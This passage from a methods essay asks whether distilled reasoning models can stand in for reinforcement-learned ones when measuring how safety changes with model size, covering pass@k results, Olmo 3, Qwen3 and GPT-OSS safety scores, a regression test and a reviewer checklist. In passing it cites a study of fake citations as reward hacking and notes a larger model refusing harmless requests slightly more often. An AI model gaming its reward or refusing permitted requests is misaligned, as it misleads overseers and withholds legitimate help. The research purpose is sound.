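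The two methods may also change different aspects of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

Reinforcement-learned models had higher pass@1 than their starting models, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. At 32B, the starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128 on one mathematics test. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce and narrows the range of problems it can solve. DeepSeek's distilled 7B, by contrast, beat its starting model at every k, which they took as evidence that distillation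 adds new reasoning patterns. This evidence comes from only one student, which was trained on an unusually large dataset.

Javaheri and colleagues found a similar contrast with much lighter distillation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k. The better method therefore depends partly on whether a study counts one attempt or many.

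Later work supports the claim about reinforcement learning in some settings and contradicts it in others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged reinforcement learning took a 4B model from finding no solutions in 128 attempts to solving every test problem in one family of puzzles. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model found solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, in the same runs,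 some problems became solvable for the first time while a growing number of others could no longer be solved.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens existing skills where a model already succeeds and may add new ones near the limit of its ability. This view fits most of the evidence better than the original claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new.

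Reinforcement learning seems to let models that already reason solve few new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reinforcement-learned models with the reasoning models they started from. The starting models included DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the score on any test, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from more often getting right the problems that the starting model could already solve.

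### What better reasoning could do to safety

Distillation may make small models more capable of harm. A student that has learned chemistry or programming from a strong teacher might give more useful answers to dangerous requests than it could have learned to give through reinforcement learning. The scores above show that DeepSeek's distilled 32B is better at science and programming than its reinforcement-learned counterpart, but it is conjecture that its harmful answers are also more useful. A judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe can't test this, because it would label both working and useless instructions unsafe.

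A small student may instead learn to write long reasoning without learning to correct itself. On ordinary tests, Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers from distilled models were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. The ratio was highest for their 0.5B student and lowest for the 14B one. The smaller models often followed dead ends or restated the problem.

They also found that reasoning examples from mathematics can hurt small models on other tasks. They trained students on the same mathematics questions with and without reasoning in the answers. On open-ended general tasks, the students trained with reasoning scored lower than those trained without it, by 23.6 points at 0.5B, 6.1 at 7B and 1.6 at 14B. DeepSeek's examples were mostly mathematics and code, so its smallest students may have a similar weakness on the open-ended requests that safety tests use.

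The most direct safety evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues' experiment, in which extended thinking helped the three largest students most. But the experiment included no reinforcement-learned models of matching sizes, so it doesn't show that distillation caused this difference. The idea that distilled small models correct unsafe reasoning less well than reinforcement-learned ones is still conjecture.

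Reasoning ability also can't explain every difference in safety. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems, far less than the distilled 32B model, but it was much safer on StrongREJECT.

### What to report beside each safety score

A study should give a reasoning score and response length for every model it tests for safety.

- **Reasoning score.** MATH-500 is a poor choice because the students from 7B to 70B all score between 89% and 95%. GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench separate them better. Each score should average several attempts per problem. With a single response to each AIME problem, Jiang and colleagues found a gap of 23.3 points between the 7B and 8B students, but DeepSeek's average over 64 attempts puts it at 5.1.
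- **Response length.** The median number of tokens should appear separately for the reasoning and the answer, and for safe and unsafe responses. An average over all responses can't show whether a model reasons longer when it fails.
- **Token limit and finish rate.** In Yang's tests, the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics solutions within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. On problems where reinforcement learning had helped under the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens, above the 68% that the reinforcement-learned models had scored under the short limit.

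Unfinished responses can even reverse a safety trend. Suppose that a small model finishes 70% of its responses and 40% of those are unsafe, while a large model finishes 95% and 35% of those are unsafe. If the judge counts unfinished responses as safe, the unsafe rate is 28% for the small model and 33% for the large one, even though the large model is safer among finished responses. Studies should report the unsafe rate for all responses and for finished ones, and check unfinished reasoning for harmful content.

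With these figures, researchers can compare a reinforcement-learned model with both the distilled model of the same size and the one closest to it in reasoning ability. For DeepSeek's reinforcement-learned 32B, the distilled Llama 8B is closest on AIME. The same-size comparison includes any effect that training has on safety by improving reasoning. Matching models on reasoning removes much of that effect but introduces differences in size and starting model, so it can't replace the same-size comparison.

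## Choose a ladder and test whether distillation can stand in

No published ladder meets every condition of the ideal experiment, so a researcher has to decide which unmet conditions matter least for their claim. Someone choosing which R1-Distill model to deploy needs only the scores of those six models, but someone studying how reinforcement-learned reasoning models change with size needs either a ladder of such models or evidence that distilled models follow the same trend.

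### Distilled ladders, released and new

The R1-Distill models cost nothing to train and already have safety results at all six sizes, but their starting models change along the ladder.

A new distillation into a single family removes that problem. The five-size distillation by Boizard and colleagues would suit a safety study, although they measured only accuracy. They trained each student for one pass over the data, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and chose the learning rate separately at each size. One of their two datasets has 1.3 million general questions and answers, so it is closer to the questions in safety tests than DeepSeek's mix of mathematics and code is.

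Their second set of students, trained on the same teacher's answers without reasoning, would also be a useful control in a safety study. It would separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of any fine-tuning on the same questions.

Boizard and colleagues repeated their main findings with a different teacher, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-49B, and a different student family, Gemma-3. Because they changed both together, either could have explained a different trend. A safety study should change only the teacher. If the budget doesn't cover every size with the second teacher, the smallest and largest are the most informative to repeat.

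Training is only part of the cost. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematics model made with reinforcement learning alone, points out that someone has to pay for the teacher's text or run the teacher to produce it. On-policy distillation needs the teacher running throughout, which for DeepSeek-R1 means at least one extra server. DeepSeek's off-policy method doesn't need the teacher running during training.

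### A reinforcement-learned ladder

The closest thing to a reinforcement-learned counterpart is the set of models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper applied RLVR to plain Qwen2.5 models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B, and to five models from other families or specialised in mathematics. Each model trained with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using the same hyperparameters, and earned a reward only for correct answers.

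Zeng and colleagues did, however, match the problems to each model's ability, using easy, medium and hard sets, because training failed when the problems were too hard. They also gave simpler prompts to the 0.5B and 1.5B models, which were poor at following instructions. Using identical questions at every size may therefore be impractical for reinforcement learning. A researcher can check whether the choice of set affects safety by training one middle-sized model separately on two of the sets and comparing the results.

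This light training raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 8.8 points at 0.5B and by 13.6 to 17.6 points at the other four sizes, but the 32B model still solved 27.2% of AIME 2024 problems, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. The 7B and 32B models already checked and corrected their own work before training, and did so about as often afterwards. A safety trend across these models would describe the effect of brief mathematics training, and might not hold for models trained for much longer.

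Cho and colleagues ran safety tests on two SimpleRL-Zoo models, both 7B. Testing SimpleRL-Zoo's other four plain Qwen2.5 models would need no training and would give a first measure of how safety changes with size in RLVR models, over a 64-fold range.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) built a more complete ladder, but for chess. It pretrained models at ten sizes. For every size it trained beyond that stage, it fine-tuned on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. This shows that the design is practical with small models. Chess puzzles are never harmful requests, however, so these models have no refusals to measure.

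### Reinforcement learning after distillation

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 reasoning models at two sizes, 7B and 32B, with checkpoints from each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that both sizes began as base models and were fine-tuned on reasoning traces written by other models. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The checkpoint after fine-tuning is therefore a distilled model, and comparing it with later checkpoints shows the effect of further training. The RL-Zero versions, which skipped distillation, exist only at 7B.

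Ettinger and colleagues scored several families on the same safety evaluation, where higher is safer.

| Models | 7B or 8B | 32B | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, after fine-tuning | 65.8 | 64.8 | −1.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think, after DPO | 67.7 | 65.3 | −2.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think, after reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 68.8 | −1.9 |
| The same, with longer training at 32B only | 70.7 | 83.6 | +12.9 |
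| R1-Distill-Qwen | 54.0 | 63.6 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3 | 68.3 | 69.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 82.9 | 82.7 | −0.2 |

In the first three rows, the larger Olmo model is no safer than the smaller one. The noisiest benchmark the researchers checked varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so these small declines are best treated as no trend. DeepSeek's two students rose by 9.6 points on the same evaluation. Using them to predict the trend in the first Olmo 3 release would have given the wrong answer, although the change from a mathematics model to a general one may explain part of DeepSeek's rise.

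Longer training then raised Olmo's safety score by 14.8 points. The first 32B release had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and a later one, Olmo 3.1, had 2,300.

Steps are a poor measure of training here because each one covered 512 attempts at 7B and 1,024 at 32B. The 7B made about 717,000 attempts and the first 32B about 768,000, which is a fairly even comparison. The later 32B made about 2.4 million if its batch size stayed the same. Its jump to +12.9 shows that the trend in a reinforcement-learned ladder can depend on when training stops at each size. Since there is no 7B with that much training, we can't conclude from the jump that larger models gain more safety from reinforcement learning.

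The two sizes differ in other details. The 32B model had twice the learning rate during reinforcement learning and 200,000 preference pairs instead of 150,000, and its fine-tuned version was an average of two runs. The sources for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data included almost 90,000 examples from three datasets about refusals and jailbreaks, so it is a poor guide to reasoning training that leaves safety out.

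One 32B fine-tuning run took 36 hours on 256 chips, or about 9,200 GPU hours, which comes to about $18,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days on 224 chips, or 27,000 GPU hours (about $54,000), and the extension took another 113,000 GPU hours (about $226,000). But they tried four learning rates for fine-tuning, which together cost more than the first reinforcement learning run. Smaller projects can be much cheaper. *Confucius3-Math* reports 13,109 GPU hours, or about $26,000, for its three stages of reinforcement learning.

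Researchers could also apply reinforcement learning to the R1-Distill models. This wouldn't show what reinforcement learning does alone, because earlier imitation changes what a model tries during training. Zeng and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning before reinforcement learning limited exploration and lowered final accuracy.

Tülu 3, an earlier family from the Allen Institute, is another option. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used its 8B and 70B versions because they share a recipe and a base family, Llama-3.1, and have checkpoints before and after fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. Because they are ordinary chat models that don't write long reasoning traces, testing them could show how RLVR affects refusals at two sizes, but not how learning to reason affects them.

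### Commercial open-weight families

Most of the models in Alibaba's Qwen3 ladder are distilled rather than reinforcement-learned. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage process for the flagship models, with two stages to develop thinking and two to add a non-thinking mode. The smaller models were distilled from larger ones, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours. The flagships are the 235B and the 32B, so the dense models from 0.6B to 14B form a distilled ladder. Adding the 32B would change the training method between the last two sizes.

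Deniz and colleagues treat the Qwen3 models as having the same post-training and differing only in size, which conflicts with Alibaba's account. Li and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B has the same problem. Alibaba also hasn't released a base version of the 32B, so outsiders can't test its starting model.

The distilled part of Qwen3 is still useful as a second distilled ladder with a different teacher. Latif and colleagues tested it at four sizes, but they ran the 0.6B and 1.7B at 16-bit precision and compressed the 4B and 8B to 4-bit. With thinking on, the largest fall in unsafe answers came between 1.7B and 4B, where the precision also changed. Running the 4B at both precisions would show whether compression contributed to that fall, though there is no particular reason to expect compression to make a model safer.

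Training can also change between generations of a family. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for text and images, describes the same kind of distillation for small models, followed by reinforcement learning that seems to apply to every size. In the safety table above, Qwen3-VL scored about 14 points higher than Qwen3 at both sizes, and neither family showed a trend with size. Two training recipes can therefore produce very different levels of safety but nearly the same trend.

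OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models, at 20B and 120B, with reinforcement learning on their chains of thought, as Hariri and colleagues note. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the models' safety training also included rewards from a judge that takes safety into account, so any trend in safety with size includes the effect of those rewards. OpenAI released only the finished models, so researchers can't measure how safe they were before that training.

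Deniz and colleagues tested both. From 20B to 120B, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 87.7 to 91.9 and the score for safety alignment from 97.5 to 98.2. The score for answering harmless requests fell from 74.5 to 72.4, so the larger model may simply refuse slightly more often. GPT-OSS-120B was also the study's general-purpose judge, so it partly graded itself. A second judge gave nearly identical scores across the whole study (correlation 0.985), but that doesn't rule out a bias of a few points towards one model.

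### What each design can support

| Design | New training | What stays the same across sizes | Safety results by size | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | None | Training examples | Six sizes | How these six models differ |
| New distillation with two teachers | One run per size and teacher | Family, kind of starting model, questions | None yet | The trend after distillation, and whether it depends on the teacher |
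| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen2.5) | None | Family, kind of starting model, hyperparameters | 7B only | The trend after light RLVR on mathematics |
| Olmo 3 Think | None | Family, kind of starting model, most of the recipe | 7B and 32B | What later training adds to distilled models |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | None | Family, general method of distillation | Four sizes, at mixed precision | The trend in a second distilled family |
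| GPT-OSS | None | Developer, general method | 20B and 120B | How two finished products differ |
| Both methods on the same starting models | Two runs per size | Everything except the method | Partial, at 7B and 32B | Whether distillation can stand in |

With a small budget, it is probably best to test the R1-Distill, SimpleRL-Zoo and Olmo 3 models on the same prompts with the same judge. If all three trends agree, distillation becomes a more plausible substitute. If they disagree, the cause will be unclear, because the training method changes along with the family, developer and data. Only the last design in the table separates these factors.

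### The test for substitution

The test needs at least two sizes from one family. At each size, the researcher makes two copies of the same starting model, distils one from a teacher and trains the other with reinforcement learning, using the same questions where possible. All the models then answer the same harmful prompts. The researcher fits this equation to the scores:

safety = a + b·log(size) + c·method + d·method·log(size)

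Here safety is the percentage of safe responses, size is in billions of parameters, and the logarithm is to base 10. Method is 0 for reinforcement learning and 1 for distillation.

- **a** is the predicted safety of a reinforcement-learned model at 1B, where log(size) is zero.
- **b** is the number of points that reinforcement-learned models gain or lose with each tenfold increase in size.
- **c** is the gap between the distilled and reinforcement-learned models at 1B. If d is zero, the gap is the same at every size, and the distilled models give the right trend at the wrong level.
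- **d** is the difference between the two slopes. Distilled models change by b + d points per tenfold increase, so unless d is close to zero, their trend is the wrong one to report for reinforcement learning.

The scores in this example are invented. The sizes are 1B and 10B, so each slope is simply the difference between two scores.

| Invented case | Reinforcement-learned, 1B → 10B | Distilled, 1B → 10B | b | c | d |
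|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trend | 60 → 75 | 45 → 60 | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| Both fall at different rates | 80 → 74 | 70 → 46 | −6 | −10 | −18 |
| Opposite trends | 70 → 64 | 50 → 62 | −6 | −20 | +18 |

When both methods have the same trend, the distilled models are 15 points less safe at both sizes, but a researcher who tested only them would still find the correct rise of 15 points. When both methods fall, the distilled models show the right direction but a decline four times too steep. The gap between the methods grows from 10 points at 1B to 28 at 10B, and continuing the lines to 100B would predict a score of 22 for distillation and 68 for reinforcement learning. Agreement on direction is therefore not enough to show that distillation can stand in for reinforcement learning. When the trends are opposite, the distilled models show the wrong direction.

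Both copies start from the same model, so any advantage that model adds equally to both cancels out of c and d. The researcher should still test the starting models to see which method changed safety.

The Olmo 3 scores illustrate the calculation on real models, although they compare distillation alone with distillation followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. From 7B to 32B, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 1.0 point and the first final models' scores by 1.9. This 0.9-point difference gives a d of about +1.4 per tenfold increase in size. With the longer training at 32B, d becomes about −21. Researchers should therefore set the amount of reinforcement learning before looking at the safety scores, or report d at several points during training.

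### A cheaper first test

Much of the data for a two-size test already exists. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with RLVR at 7B and 32B, but tested two distilled models, OpenThinker and s1.1, only at 32B. Both projects have 7B models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Running the same five sets of harmful requests on those 7B models would complete the comparison without training any new models.

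The harm rate after RLVR was about 3 points lower at 32B than at 7B. If distillation follows the same trend, OpenThinker-7B should have a harm rate of about 28%, since OpenThinker-32B's was 25%. With 1,418 requests, a result more than about 4 points from 28% would be hard to explain by the choice of prompts. It would be evidence that the harm rate changes differently with size under these two recipes, but it wouldn't be evidence about DeepSeek's much heavier distillation.

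### How precise the answer has to be

The estimate of d combines four scores and their errors. With 500 prompts per model, scores near 50% and sizes ten times apart, its standard error is about 4.5 points if the scores are independent. The 95% confidence interval would then extend almost 9 points either side, so a study could find no significant difference even if a large one existed. With 3,000 prompts per model, the interval would extend about 3.6 points either side, and comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably narrow it further.

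The researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points per tenfold increase in size, and accept distillation as a substitute only if the whole interval for d lies within it, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the slopes match. The margin depends on how the trend will be used, and it can be wider for a study of whether safety rises at all than for a forecast about a much larger model.

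More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. An equation with four terms fits four models exactly, which leaves nothing to estimate that variation from. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would address this directly. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.1 points, the largest figure Zhang and colleagues reported, it would add an error of about 2.2 points to d.

The choice of measurement scale can also create or hide a difference. Suppose one method raises safety from 90% to 95% and the other from 50% to 68%. The second gains 18 points and the first gains 5, but both roughly double the odds of a safe response. A constant gap in percentage points is not a constant gap in odds, and scores near 100% have little room to rise. A study should name its main scale in advance and also report the other.

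### Why two sizes can't establish a curve

If the gap between the methods clearly changes from one model size to another, that is enough to show that their trends differ. But finding the same gap at 7B and 32B doesn't show that the trends match, because the gap could still be different at 14B or above 32B.

Two points also can't show whether a trend bends. Deniz and colleagues report overall scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family that rise from 59.0 at 0.8B to 73.4 at 4B, then only to 76.3 at 27B. These scores average nine areas, including privacy and factual accuracy as well as safety. On a logarithmic size scale, a straight line between the smallest and largest models predicts 66.9 at 4B, which is 6.5 points too low. The line implies a gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, but the actual gain was about 21 points per tenfold increase below 4B and 3.5 above it.

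Testing a third size can reveal a bend in the curve, but not whether the bend is a plateau, a peak or the result of one unusual model. The five sizes that Canale recommends are a reasonable minimum for describing a curve. If a project can run both methods at only two sizes, it can use the smallest and largest, and train only distilled models in between. Researchers could then check the distilled curve against reinforcement-learned models at both ends.

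### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the claim concern particular released models, distilled models in general, or reinforcement-learned ones? Were those the models that the authors tested?
- Does the developer's own documentation say how it trained each size, and does the method change along the ladder?
- For reinforcement learning, how many attempts did each size make, and who decided when to stop?
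- Did every size run at the same numerical precision, with the same thinking setting and token limit?
- How does the study count missing answers? VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of one set of requests in Latif and colleagues' tests. Counting the rest as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.
- Is the judge one of the tested models, or from the same family?
- If distilled models stand in for reinforcement-learned ones, does the study report d with a confidence interval and a margin chosen in advance?
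- Does the study record the exact version of every model? *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tied each open model to a specific revision of its files.

### Wording for claims of different strength

The words in brackets are for the study to fill in.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Tests of the R1-Distill models | "Among the six R1-Distill models, the larger ones gave more safe responses on [test]. Their starting models also differ." |
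| One family distilled from one teacher | "In [family] models distilled from [teacher], safety rose by [number] points per tenfold increase in size." |
| The same trend with two unrelated teachers | "Safety rose with size after distillation from either of two teachers." |
| Both methods at two sizes, with d inside the margin | "Between [size] and [size], the distilled and reinforcement-learned trends differed by less than [margin]." |
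| Both methods at two sizes, with d clearly different from zero | "Safety changed with size at different rates under the two methods, so the distilled trend should not stand in for the other." |
| Both methods at five or more sizes, with a steady gap | "For this family and these recipes, distilled models reproduced the reinforcement-learned trend from [size] to [size]." |
| Several families, teachers and reinforcement learning recipes, all with a steady gap | "Distilled models are a reasonable substitute for studying this trend within the range tested." |
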